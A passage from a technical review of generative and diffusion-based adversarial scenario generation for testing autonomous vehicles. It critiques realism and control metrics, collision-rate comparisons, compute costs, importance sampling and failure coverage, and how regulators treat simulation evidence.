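Driving companies are investing in generative simulators, but there is little public evidence that they use them for adversarial tests. Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model in February, basing it on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates interactive three-dimensional environments. Waymo's model produces camera and LiDAR data, and engineers can change a scene through text, driving inputs or the layout of the road and traffic. According to TTNews, a spokeswoman said the model lets Waymo explore situations its fleet never observed.

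Waymo's examples include a tornado and an encounter with an elephant. An engineer can request rare events like these without knowing whether the car will cope, whereas an adversarial test would search for events that the car handles badly. The World Model's published features would suit such a search, but they do not show that Waymo runs one or that the model generates its data by diffusion. *Drive&Gen* does use a diffusion video generator, but Wang and colleagues used it to vary weather and time of day, not to create dangerous traffic.

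Manufacturers are more clearly linked to adversarial video through joint research. Two of the five researchers who developed the attacks on one planner work at Mercedes-Benz, and the 2025 version of Challenger by Xu and colleagues had three co-authors from the carmaker Geely. Neither paper reports using its method to approve a production vehicle. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing in industry, describes SafeMVDrive as a possible future direction because integrating such a pipeline into existing test tools would take considerable engineering work.

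## How realism, control and cost are measured

A generator of adversarial traffic can cause more collisions by making vehicles drive badly, so most papers report a measure of realism alongside the collision rate. Nearly all of these measures compare generated traffic with recordings of ordinary driving. Each of the common measures gives good scores to some scenarios that are clearly unsuitable for testing.

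### Histograms of acceleration and jerk

The realism deviation reported for CTG and Safe-Sim is a distance between histograms. Researchers collect the forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk of the simulated vehicles, make a histogram of each quantity, and compare it with the histogram for recorded driving. The usual comparison is the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance:

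$$W(P,Q)=\int\lvert F_P(x)-F_Q(x)\rvert\,dx.$$

Here $F_P(x)$ is the share of generated values below $x$, and $F_Q(x)$ is the same share for recorded values. The score is the average distance over the three quantities.

A histogram omits when each value occurred and where the other vehicles were. If a generator copies a recorded lane change but starts it two seconds later, when another car is in the gap, the accelerations and jerk still match the recording exactly. The score is therefore perfect, even though the vehicle steers into a clearly visible car.

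Pooling vehicles also hides abnormal driving. If one vehicle in twenty drives wildly and the rest match the recordings, the distance is a twentieth of what it would be for that vehicle alone. Safe-Sim calculates its score over all vehicles except the ego vehicle, so the adversarial vehicle has little influence on the score in busy scenes.

Scores also differ in scale between papers. Safe-Sim's are below 1, whereas *RiskFlow* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports values between 6 and 12 for the same three quantities. Comparing one half of the recordings with the other would give readers a reference point by showing how much distance arises by chance.

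Some papers instead measure the distance between simulated and recorded positions. *BITS* (2022) considers this unsuitable for judging realism, because it penalises a car for turning left where the recorded driver went straight on. The measure is even less suitable for adversarial traffic, since an attack has to depart from the recording. Rempe and colleagues scored attackers by their likelihood under a learned traffic model. STRIVE searches that same model for its attacks, so the score favoured STRIVE over the method it was compared with.

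Other definitions of realism have little in common with these. *RIFT* (2025) tests whether speeds and accelerations follow a normal distribution, a test that real city traffic would probably fail because many vehicles are standing still. *Learning from Risk* (2025) combines smoothness with several statistics of the generator's latent codes.

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, the benchmark on which VBD competed, would detect the mistimed lane change. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) lists its nine measures in three groups: motion, interactions and the map. The interaction group includes collisions and the distance to the nearest object. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) explains that, for each measure, the benchmark builds a histogram from many simulated versions of a scene to estimate how likely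 the recorded behaviour was. Recorded scenes contain hardly any collisions, so a successful adversarial generator would lose points. The benchmark is therefore better suited to checking a traffic model before anyone guides it towards dangerous scenarios.

### Off-road driving, collisions, images and human judges

Safe-Sim's off-road rate is the share of vehicles that leave the road at any point, while RiskFlow's is the share of all vehicles' combined time spent off the road. If one of ten vehicles cuts across a pavement for half a second in a 20-second scene, the rate is 10% by Safe-Sim's measure and 0.25% by RiskFlow's. A car that drives the wrong way down a street adds nothing to either rate because it never leaves the road.

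A low collision rate among the other vehicles may mean that they drive sensibly, or that they stop whenever the adversarial vehicle approaches. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) warns that a generator can keep its collision rate low by producing ordinary scenes, so it also measures the shortest time to collision between the ego vehicle and the vehicle ahead. This measure does not cover cars approaching from the side.

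These measures can conflict. In *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (2023), traffic models trained by imitation matched recorded distributions well but committed many infractions, while those trained by reinforcement learning committed fewer infractions but matched the distributions less closely. Reporting only one kind of measure can therefore hide a model's weakness on the other.

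For camera images, the usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance. A recognition network turns every image into a list of features, and the distance compares the mean $m$ and covariance $C$ of these features for real ($r$) and generated ($g$) images:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert m_r-m_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(C_r+C_g-2(C_rC_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

Shuffling a video's frames does not change this number, so a video in which the adversarial car jumps back and forth between frames can still score well.

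People would notice a car that jumps, but they usually judge one clip at a time. A driver who cuts in without looking is believable in a single clip. If the drivers in a hundred clips all cut in at exactly the moment when the ego vehicle can no longer avoid a collision, people may accept each clip even though the set as a whole is implausible.

No recording exists of a traffic scene after an intervention alters it, so similarity to recordings is weak evidence that the simulated traffic remains valid. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that earlier surveys do not address whether it does.

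### What control means in practice

A controllable generator should at least produce the requested property, leave other properties unchanged when one setting is changed, and still give varied results for the same request. Papers report fairly often whether the requested property appears. They report whether changing one setting affects other properties mostly as a by-product of ablations, and they usually measure variety across a whole test set rather than for a single request.

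The type-match rate measures how often generated collisions are of the requested type. *CCFM* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to evaluate a flow-matching generator that distinguishes rear-end, side, cut-in and head-on collisions. Each type has a target contact point, relative heading and severity. At every generation step, the method replaces the adversarial vehicle's actions with the nearest sequence that would meet these targets.

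On nuScenes, 84.3% of the resulting events matched the target type when CCFM chose the target that best suited each scene. With the type fixed in advance, the match rate was 70.7% for rear-end collisions, 16.4% for head-on, 14.5% for side and 4.6% for cut-in. The cut-in setting caused a collision in 40% of scenes, so if the match rate counts only collisions, the requested cut-in collision occurred in about 2% of scenes. Some cut-ins may have been counted as another type because of where the cars touched. Even so, these results do not support the paper's claim that the method guarantees precise control. Its constraints apply to a plan, and the ego vehicle can react before the adversarial vehicle completes it.

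*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests more strictly whether a scenario meets the request. The checking programs share no code with the formulas that define the scenario. A scenario is valid only if the threat occurs, the attacker stays on the road and clear of third parties, and the generated ego vehicle avoids a collision (except when another vehicle hits it from behind). The starting scene must not already meet these conditions.

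They also ran CTG++ with its published guidance on 100 cut-in and 100 braking cases from nuScenes, and found only 1 valid cut-in scenario and 27 valid braking scenarios. In its developers' own test, CTG++ had met a request for a collision with an average violation of zero. The two results are compatible because a loss function can measure whether two cars collided without checking whether the ego vehicle could have avoided it. The new test also put CTG++ at a disadvantage, because its published losses cover collisions and stopping but not cut-ins.

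One setting can affect several properties. Raising Safe-Sim's weight on time to collision from 0 to 1 and then to 2 moved the average collision angle from −7° to 0° and then to −17°, while the relative speed fell slightly and then rose. In CCFM, adding the heading constraint raised the relative speed by 0.3 m/s, although it has a different purpose. Adding the severity constraint then raised the speed by another 0.2 m/s.

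Variety is easy to overstate when collisions are rare. The CCFM paper measures how evenly collisions are spread over the front, rear and sides of the ego vehicle, and CCDiff scored best even though it caused collisions in only 4% of scenes. Repeating the same scene with different random seeds, as Chang and colleagues did, is more informative, though they used only three seeds.

Some papers use the word "controllability" for measures that don't show whether a user gets the scenario they asked for. *RIFT* includes collisions per kilometre and time off the road among its controllability measures, and RiskFlow's controllability score is a rescaled collision rate.

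### Why collision rates cannot be ranked

CCFM's collision rate ranges from 36.1% for eight-second nuScenes scenes with the PDM planner to 95.2% for 20-second nuPlan scenes with a rule-based planner. Because the range is so wide, comparing just one of these figures with another paper's result could be misleading.

STRIVE's results on nuScenes already varied widely between studies, and the reruns in the CCFM study add to that variation. Both studies below used STRIVE's rule-based planner.

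| Method and dataset | Collision rate in the Safe-Sim study | Collision rate in the CCFM study |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-Sim, nuScenes | 43.2% | 25.8% |
| STRIVE, nuScenes | 36.4% | 20.8% |
| Safe-Sim, nuPlan | 80% | 42.1% |

The figures in the last column are for eight-second scenes. Extending the scenes to 20 seconds raised Safe-Sim's rates only to 26.1% and 50.6%, so duration does not explain the gap. The choice of scenes or details of the implementation may explain it. In both studies, Safe-Sim caused more collisions than STRIVE and had the better realism score, although the figures differed.

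The choice of starting scenes can change a result before any generator runs. In their comparison of methods, Zeng and colleagues discarded 54% of the scenes from CommonRoad, a collection of driving scenarios, because the ego vehicle's initial path already failed. Discarding these scenes is reasonable if the aim is to isolate the effect of an attack, but it changes the test set. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) shows some of this selection by reporting the share of original scenes from which a method can produce a collision.

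Papers also define collisions differently. *SaFeR* (2026), for instance, measures its collision rate on an ego vehicle that replays its recording and cannot react.

| Work | What its collision figure counts |
|---|---|
| CCFM | Scenes in which the adversarial vehicle and the ego vehicle collide |
| RiskFlow | Scenes in which any two vehicles collide |
| *SaFeR* | Collisions with a replayed ego vehicle |
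| *Conditional Flow-VAE* | Average share of road users that collide in a scene |
| *RIFT* | Collisions per kilometre driven |

For LD-Scene, Peng and colleagues report separate rates for collisions between the adversarial vehicle and the ego vehicle, between either of them and other traffic, and among the other vehicles. Readers can at least distinguish the collisions a tester would want from the others.

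### Shared benchmarks and repeated experiments

SafeBench, which runs in CARLA, is the closest thing to a common test for adversarial generators. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) used it to compare methods on the same eight base scenarios and routes, from which each method generated 800 test cases. None of the generators named in that comparison is a guided diffusion model, but the same set-up could be used to test one.

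Because there are no standard metrics, *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes three scores, for academic influence, reproducibility and coverage of operating conditions. These may help someone choose a method, but they do not measure whether its scenarios are realistic or reveal faults.

The reruns of Safe-Sim and CTG++ are useful partial replications, though both come from teams presenting a competing method. A neutral team would need to repeat the original test on the original scenes, then change the planner, the scenes and the definition of a collision one at a time.

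### Where the computing time goes

In closed-loop simulation, the number of passes through the denoising network is roughly

$$N=N_{\text{replans}}\times N_{\text{denoising steps}}\times N_{\text{vehicles}}\times N_{\text{candidates}}.$$

With Safe-Sim's settings, an eight-second scene takes 16 rounds of planning with 100 denoising steps each, or 1,600 denoising steps per vehicle and candidate. Guidance adds gradient calculations. A graphics processor can handle vehicles and candidates in parallel, and some models generate all vehicles jointly, but the planning rounds must run one after another. In the CCFM study, extending the nuScenes scenes from 8 to 20 seconds increased Safe-Sim's running time in proportion, from 129 to 323 seconds.

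Song and colleagues list heavy computation as a common limitation of generative testing, and Nie and colleagues made it their main objection to diffusion in adversarial training. Using fewer denoising steps helps only if denoising takes up most of the time. CCFM uses fewer steps than diffusion, yet it was barely faster than Safe-Sim on nuScenes (123 against 129 seconds) and slower on nuPlan (356 against 271 seconds), presumably because enforcing its constraints takes a long time.

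### RiskFlow and one-step generation

RiskFlow, published in June 2026, reduces the 100 denoising steps to one. It generates accelerations and yaw rates with MeanFlow, a version of flow matching that learns average velocities. As in Adversarial Flow Matching, a single pass then turns noise $\epsilon$ into a finished sample, here a sequence of actions:

$$a=\epsilon+u_\theta(\epsilon,0,1;C).$$

The numbers 0 and 1 mark the start and end of the path, and $C$ describes the map and the recent motion of all vehicles.

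Training examples do not contain average velocities, so the method derives them from instantaneous ones. If $v$ is the instantaneous velocity and $u$ the average velocity from time $t$ to time $r$, then $(r-t)\,u=\int_t^r v\,ds$. Differentiating with respect to $t$ gives

$$v=u+(t-r)\frac{du}{dt}.$$

On a straight path from noise to a recorded action sequence $a^\ast$, the target for $v$ is $a^\ast-\epsilon$. RiskFlow calculates the right-hand side from its network, limits the size of the derivative for stability, and trains the result to match this target. The loss also compares the positions and speeds that follow from the actions.

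Guidance comes after generation. A ranking by time to collision selects $K$ vehicles before the simulation starts, and 30 gradient steps adjust their actions to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}=50\sum_{i\in A}\sum_{\ell}\min_{j\notin A}\lVert p_i^\ell-p_j^\ell\rVert+\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}.$$

Here $A$ is the set of selected vehicles, $p_i^\ell$ is the position of vehicle $i$ at future time $\ell$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}$ penalises leaving the road. The first term draws each selected vehicle towards the nearest vehicle outside the set. These steps use the equations of motion but require no further passes through the network. The vehicles then follow the plan for half a second before RiskFlow generates a new one.

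On one graphics processor, RiskFlow took 1.35 hours for 100 nuScenes scenes with five guided vehicles, compared with 2.77 for CTG, 6.25 for CCDiff and 30.27 for CTG++. It was 22 times as fast as CTG++ but only twice as fast as CTG, although CTG and CTG++ both use 100 denoising steps. If a network pass and all other work took as long in RiskFlow as in CTG, RiskFlow's single pass would account for only about 1% of its running time. This estimate is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that speeding up generation further would save little time here. The speed comparison omits STRIVE, which caused the most collisions with five guided vehicles.

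The next table shows what each part of the method contributes when five vehicles are guided. Kinematic deviation is the average histogram distance for acceleration and jerk.

| Version | Scenes with any collision | Moments off-road | Kinematic deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, unguided | 48% | 4.25% | 10.94 |
| Diffusion, full guidance | 46% | 1.02% | 11.08 |
| MeanFlow, unguided | 49% | 2.03% | 7.54 |
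| MeanFlow, map guidance only | 44% | 0.89% | 7.39 |
| RiskFlow (MeanFlow, full guidance) | 46% | 0.89% | 7.69 |

MeanFlow's accelerations and jerk were closer to recorded driving than diffusion's, and the two had the same collision rate under full guidance. The adversarial term added very few collisions compared with map guidance alone, in two of 100 scenes for one number of guided vehicles and in one scene for each of the others. With any number of guided vehicles, RiskFlow caused fewer collisions than its unguided generator. The paper's discussion of the adversarial term leaves out this comparison.

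The nuScenes recordings contain no collisions, so if a model produces collisions in half of its unguided scenes, those collisions are errors. RiskFlow's controllability score counts them as successes. Li and colleagues also don't name a planner under test, which limits what the collisions show, as it did for CCDiff.

Differences between methods look larger in the scores than in the raw collision rates. With five guided vehicles, RiskFlow's controllability score is 0.55, against 0.36 for CTG and 0.86 for STRIVE. The published raw rates imply that a score of 0 corresponds to collisions in about 34% of scenes and a score of 1 to about 56%, so RiskFlow had about four more scenes with a collision than CTG and seven fewer than STRIVE. RiskFlow also had the highest realism score of all the methods, 0.74 against 0.64 for CTG and 0.32 for STRIVE, but displacement from the recording makes up half of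 that score.

One-step generation also leaves no later denoising steps to correct a guided trajectory. Evidence on whether this matters is mixed. In CTG's experiments, optimising finished trajectories worked worse than guiding the denoising. Zeng and colleagues found that guidance during sampling worked worse, because the next denoising step pulled the vehicles back towards normal driving.

### Comparisons under an equal computing budget

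Testers need to know how many useful scenarios an hour of computing produces. Dividing the running times in the CCFM study by the collision rates gives about 2,240 seconds per collision for STRIVE, 500 for Safe-Sim and 265 for CCFM on nuScenes. Diffusion is clearly faster than STRIVE's search by this measure, but STRIVE is an elaborate method, so the comparison doesn't show whether diffusion is also faster than simpler ones. The study also doesn't separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones.

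Zeng and colleagues come closer to an equal-budget test by giving every competing objective 1,200 gradient steps on the same starting scenes. Their own method, which plans the attack and then the ego vehicle's response, could use up to 1,200 steps for each of the two vehicles. It produced valid scenarios in 71% of 400 cases, compared with about 57% for a hand-written objective whose weights they tuned separately for each type of scenario.

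This experiment compares ways of editing a scene rather than diffusion with simpler search, but one of its controls gives indirect evidence on the second comparison. In the CommonRoad scenes, the surrounding vehicles came from recordings, and a diffusion planner supplied only the ego vehicle's initial path. Replacing it with a conventional planner that samples candidate paths gave the same rate of valid scenarios. On this dataset, the later search seems to matter more than whether diffusion produced the starting path. A direct test would give a guided diffusion model and a plain search over accelerations the same computing time against the same planner, then count the distinct, avoidable failures each finds.

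## What generated failures say about risk on the road

A generator's collision rate measures how often its attacks succeed, so it is not a crash rate for real traffic. What a tester can learn about road risk from generated failures depends on the claim those failures are meant to support.

| Claim | What the tester needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| This failure is possible | One crash of the real system, or a faithful copy, in a situation that could arise | Errors in the simulator |
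| The system fails in these ways | Samples that reach every important kind of failure, in roughly natural proportions | Kinds of failure that the generator misses |
| Failure has this probability | The natural distribution of situations, and a weight for each sample relative to it | Errors in the rare part of that distribution |

A generator does not have to be accurate to show that a failure is possible. In *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, by Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), a diffusion model generates an input and predicts how the system will respond. Only the input goes to the simulator, which computes the true response. A wrong prediction therefore wastes a run but cannot produce a false failure, at least if the simulator is right.

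A claim about how a system fails needs more care. Safe-Sim, for example, lets its user choose the type of collision, so the mix of collisions in its output partly reflects that choice.

### Recovering the natural rate from steered samples

A claim about the probability of a collision requires a probability distribution. As an invented example, suppose the smallest gap $g$ between two cars follows a normal distribution $p(g)$ with a mean of 10 metres and a standard deviation of 3 metres, and a negative gap means a collision. Collisions then occur in 0.043% of cases, or about one in 2,300.

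To get more of them, a tester multiplies the density by $e^{-g}$, which favours small gaps. This is the kind of steering that guidance aims for, with $-g$ as the reward. The natural average of $e^{-g}$ is $e^{-10+9/2}=e^{-5.5}$, so the steered density is

$$q(g)=\frac{p(g)\,e^{-g}}{e^{-5.5}}=p(g)\,e^{5.5-g}.$$

It is again a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 metres, but its mean is $10-3^2=1$ metre. Collisions now make up 37% of the samples, about 860 times the natural rate.

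Importance sampling recovers the natural rate by giving each sample the weight $p(g)/q(g)$:

$$\hat P=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[g_i<0]\,w(g_i),\qquad w(g)=e^{g-5.5}.$$

A collision with a gap of 0 metres gets a weight of 0.0041, and one with a gap of −3 metres gets 0.0002. Among 1,000 steered samples, about 369 are collisions, with an average weight of 0.00116. Their weights add up to 0.43, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.043% again.

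If the weights are known, an estimate with a standard error of 10% takes about 430 steered samples, compared with 233,000 natural ones.

A tester who doesn't know the constant 5.5 can instead use $e^{g}$ as the weight and divide by the sum of the weights over all samples. But most of that sum comes from ordinary gaps of around 10 metres, which the steered sampler seldom produces, so the same accuracy would take about 810,000 samples, more than plain simulation needs.

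Even a correct collision probability applies to only one kind of situation, while the total crash rate also includes crashes in all the other situations where the system can fail. If the situation tested occurs every 10 kilometres, a natural rate of 0.043% means one such collision in about 23,000 kilometres. Someone who mistook the steered rate for the natural one would expect one every 27 kilometres.

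### Why guided diffusion models do not supply these weights

The example works because both densities have simple formulas. A diffusion model's density does not, because the model can reach the same sample along many denoising paths and the density is an integral over all of them. As Khandait and colleagues note, classical importance sampling needs an explicit likelihood or an ideal reference distribution, and realistic tests of autonomous systems rarely have either.

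One could instead weight the whole denoising path, since each step is a Gaussian with a known mean. Suppose guidance shifts the mean by $d_t$ at step $t$, and the sampler then adds the noise $\sigma_t z_t$. The logarithm of the path's weight is

$$\log w=-\sum_t\left(\frac{\lVert d_t\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\frac{d_t\cdot z_t}{\sigma_t}\right).$$

This is exact, but the random second term adds up over the steps. If every shift is half as long as $\sigma_t$, the standard deviation of $\log w$ after 100 steps is 5. A path one standard deviation above the average then has about 150 times the weight of a typical path, and a handful of samples determine the estimate. In a closed-loop simulation with 16 rounds of planning, the standard deviation would be 20. Many generators also keep the best of several candidates, which the formula does not cover.

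Even perfect weights would give only the risk under the unguided model, which can be wrong about ordinary traffic, as RiskFlow's many unguided collisions show. If a model learned a standard deviation of 3.3 metres instead of 3 in the example above, that small error would raise its natural collision rate to 0.12%, nearly three times the true rate. Khandait and colleagues warn that stronger steering finds more failures but may also magnify the model's errors.

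*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes an importance-sampling estimator with guarantees for a finite number of samples. These guarantees cover random sampling error, but the natural distribution must still come from another source.

### Learning the failure distribution

Delecki and colleagues train a diffusion model on failures instead of using guidance. Their method, DiFS, starts with disturbances, such as random sensor errors, drawn from an assumed natural distribution. It simulates each one and records the robustness, which is the remaining safety margin. A diffusion model then learns to generate disturbances for a given robustness. In each later round, the model generates disturbances for margins between failure and the current threshold, and the simulator measures the actual margins. DiFS then lowers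 the threshold and retrains the model on the samples below it. The rounds stop when the threshold reaches failure.

The system under test can be a black box, and no recorded crashes are needed. The first batch has natural proportions, and conditioning on robustness helps preserve them. However, the model generates later batches, which enter the training data without importance weights, so a kind of failure that it generates too rarely early on may remain under-represented.

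To check for this, Delecki and colleagues collected about 1,000 true failures for each of five test problems by plain simulation and measured coverage:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\Big[\min_j\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert\le r_i\Big].$$

Here $x_i$ is a true failure, $y_j$ is a generated one, and $r_i$ is the distance from $x_i$ to its fifth-nearest true neighbour. Coverage is the share of true failures that have a generated failure nearby.

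The team needed two billion simulations for the rarest failure, a simulated lunar lander missing its pad. DiFS used 100,000 and reached 88% coverage, and 67% of its samples were failures. Adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely failure, had a higher share of failures (91%) but only 3% coverage.

### Failures at a four-way intersection

DiFS assumes a fixed starting situation, but Wang, Schlichting and colleagues extended it to a simulated intersection where the starting positions and speeds vary. An ego vehicle arrives from the south and one other vehicle from any of the four directions. The diffusion model receives the starting state and a target for the smallest distance between the vehicles, and generates a sequence of 23 errors in the other vehicle's observed position and velocity. In each round, it retrains on samples whose distances fall below a cutoff set by the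 lowest 10% of the new distances. The team trained a separate model for each direction, which took 16 to 90 hours on one older graphics processor.

The table compares the models with plain simulation and with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a Gaussian distribution to the failures.

| Other vehicle comes from | Collisions per million runs, plain simulation | Collisions among diffusion samples | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy method |
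|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.5 | 21.3% | 80% | No failures found |
| West | 22 | 0.9% | 43% | 24% |
| East | 92 | 1.6% | 78% | 38% |
| North | 757 | 0.5% | 90% | 48% |

The diffusion models found a wider variety of failures than the cross-entropy method for every direction of traffic. With traffic from the west, however, more than half of the true failures had no generated failure nearby.

The collision rates of the generated samples are a misleading guide to risk, because they are highest for the safest direction of traffic and lowest for the most dangerous. An engineer who used them to decide what to repair first would start with collisions with traffic from the south, which are naturally about 500 times rarer than those with traffic from the north. The natural rates in the table come from plain simulation, because the diffusion models do not estimate them.

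The test problem is also simple. It has only two vehicles, both of which follow the Intelligent Driver Model along their lanes, and the ego vehicle can accelerate or brake but cannot swerve. The published size of the sensor noise is doubtful, because its standard deviation is about 2.6 units of length and a lane is only 0.04 units wide. The simulation presumably scales the noise differently, but readers cannot tell how it compares with a real sensor's errors.

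### Failures of a commercial planner

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies DiFS and adaptive stress testing to the planner of an automated truck from Torc Robotics, where three of the nine researchers work. In the simulation, a car and the truck end up in the same motorway lane after a cut-in, while noise distorts the truck's estimate of the car's position.

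With this noise, the Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40% of ordinary runs, while the commercial planner did not crash in any of 2,000. Failure rates for simple driver models are therefore weak evidence about commercial systems. On the commercial planner, DiFS caused 9 collisions in 300 runs, and adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 95% of 300 runs.

The higher rate is less informative than it looks. The average log-probability of the noise was −2,870 in the collisions from adaptive stress testing and −1,491 in those from DiFS, and a difference of one unit changes the likelihood by a factor of $e$. The figures are not strictly comparable, because each sum stops at the moment of the crash. But Warner and colleagues found the DiFS noise about as likely as the noise in ordinary runs, so the noise from adaptive stress testing would practically never occur under the assumed distribution.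 Calling those collisions possible is a very weak claim, because a Gaussian never rules out any error completely.

Four of the nine DiFS collisions could have been avoided only if the truck had braked harder than 7 m/s², so the researchers class them as unavoidable. They attribute the other five to the planner. These five are useful to an engineer, but the experiment doesn't show how often such crashes would occur. The 3% collision rate for DiFS is not an estimate of the natural rate, and the 2,000 ordinary runs produced no collisions, which is compatible at 95% confidence with any rate up to 0.15%.

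Warner and colleagues also found three groups of similar failures among 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing. They computed a typical noise sequence for each group, and these sequences caused collisions again in every scenario tested. The trained attack also caused a collision in all 200 runs in which the cut-in was moved 5 metres closer or further away. The failures can therefore be reproduced without exact timing, although they still depend on very unlikely noise.

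The researchers treat the assumed noise as a requirement that the truck's sensors must meet, rather than measuring their real errors, and argue that a sensor with smaller errors should be at least as safe. This is a sensible way to avoid an expensive measurement, but safety also depends on how errors are related over time. The noise model adds up the log-probability of each moment separately, which treats successive errors as independent. Under that assumption, the chance that 20 errors average at least one standard deviation in a given direction is about four in a million. A badly calibrated sensor could routinely have such a lasting offset.

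Lasting offsets are an effective way to cause failures. Delecki and colleagues found that the lunar lander missed its pad mainly when its readings had a nearly constant error. A model with independent noise can find such failures and still greatly underestimate how often they happen.

### When a generator finds no failure

A search that finds no failures is evidence of safety only if the generator could have found any that exist. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) similarly states that in importance sampling, the sampler must be able to reach the whole failure region.

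In practice, the sampler must also reach each part of the failure region often enough. Suppose, in the example with two cars, a gap of more than 19 metres also leads to a crash because a third car pulls into it. This happens in 0.135% of natural cases, so the total crash rate is 0.18%. The steered sampler produces such a gap about once in a billion samples, so it would almost certainly miss these crashes. The weighted estimate would then stay at 0.04%, with no sign that anything was wrong. If one of these crashes did appear, its weight would be at least 700,000, which would make the estimate far too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem for rare failures of language models, where an estimate can collapse even though the sampler finds more failures than before.

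A diffusion model can miss failures because its training data lacks the relevant conditions. nuPlan contains no night driving, for example, so a traffic model trained on it cannot show that a planner is safe at night. Song and colleagues list poor generalisation to under-represented data as a common limitation of generative testing. A model can also miss failures that depend on something the test does not vary. Warner and colleagues changed only the perceived position of the nearest vehicle, so their search could not find a crash caused by a vehicle that the sensors missed. Finally, a model can stop generating some kinds of failure during training, as seems to have happened with traffic from the west at the simulated intersection.

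Measuring coverage requires true failures to compare against, and these are hardest to get for the systems that matter most. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues ran about 771 million simulations to collect them. At 47 seconds per run, that many runs of the truck simulator would take more than a thousand years if done one after another.

An easier check is to plant faults in a copy of the driving system, for example by making it ignore vehicles coming from the left at certain speeds, and count how many the generator finds. Finding them does not prove that the generator would find unknown faults, but if it misses them, its failure to find other faults is poor evidence that the system is safe.

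### Whether the failures recur outside the simulator

The most direct evidence that generated failures carry over to real vehicles comes from perception attacks, in which commercial cars misread printed images from diffusion models. Evidence for traffic scenarios is weaker because researchers tested DiffScene, Safe-Sim, AdvDiffuser and LD-Scene in simulators or on recorded scenes. Warner and colleagues, whose work came closest to a product, say they did not explore the gap between simulation and reality.

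Some results, such as the improvement Seyam and colleagues found with a different renderer, suggest that failures found in one simulator also occur in another. But two simulators can share errors, for instance in how they model tyre grip.

A track test would be more convincing. Engineers could pick generated failures at random, reproduce the other vehicle's motion with a soft dummy car, and count how many crashes recur. They would also need to run scenarios that the system passed in simulation, because a simulator can make driving too easy and miss real failures. Failures that depend on a particular sequence of sensor errors would be hard to reproduce without feeding those errors into the car's software.

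Crash records can help show whether a generated situation is plausible. However, DiffScene's three traffic situations come from an official crash typology, so the resemblance between its crashes and recorded ones does not independently confirm that they are plausible. The records also mostly describe human drivers, who fail for different reasons than automated systems do. A generated crash without a counterpart in the records may be unrealistic, or it may result from a mistake that only an automated system would make.

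### What regulators ask of simulation evidence

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. They consist of a Global Technical Regulation and a UN Regulation for vehicle approval, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists as No. 185. Reports differ on when the rules take effect, possibly because the two instruments have different dates. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an expected date within about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027.

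Under the new rules, manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal for the technical regulation, they must do this in a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe. The safety case has to combine evidence from virtual, track and real-world testing, so simulation alone is not enough. Manufacturers must also monitor vehicles after they go on sale.

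The simulation tools must meet what WAM calls "strict credibility criteria". A proposed amendment from June 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. The European Commission had proposed explaining how assessors choose scenarios for their own confirmatory tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the choice depends on the driving feature, the conditions it is designed for and the claims in the safety case, and virtual tests should stay within what the toolchain can do.

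The European Union's approval rules similarly require manufacturers to validate their simulation tools, as Song and colleagues note. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the procedures for fully automated vehicles in March 2026. The UN rules on driver assistance, published in EUR-Lex, also have an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains. In October 2026, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 34506, a scheme for qualifying virtual test environments in open and closed loop (ISO, 2026). It does not cover validating individual simulation models. If a learned traffic generator counts as such a model, its developer would need separate evidence that it is valid.

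The accuracy required of virtual tests is not fully settled. Participants in a May 2026 workshop on virtual testing for vehicle regulations still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026). Draft guidance on the automated driving rules, which covers simulation credibility, was due to go to the responsible UN working party in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

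These requirements focus on whether a test is credible and relevant, so a scenario from a diffusion model could probably qualify. The manufacturer would have to show that the scenario falls within the system's intended operating conditions and that the toolchain simulates it accurately enough. This is easiest to show when the diffusion model generates only the motion of other vehicles and a validated simulator handles everything else. It is harder with generated camera video, where the model also produces the driving system's camera input.

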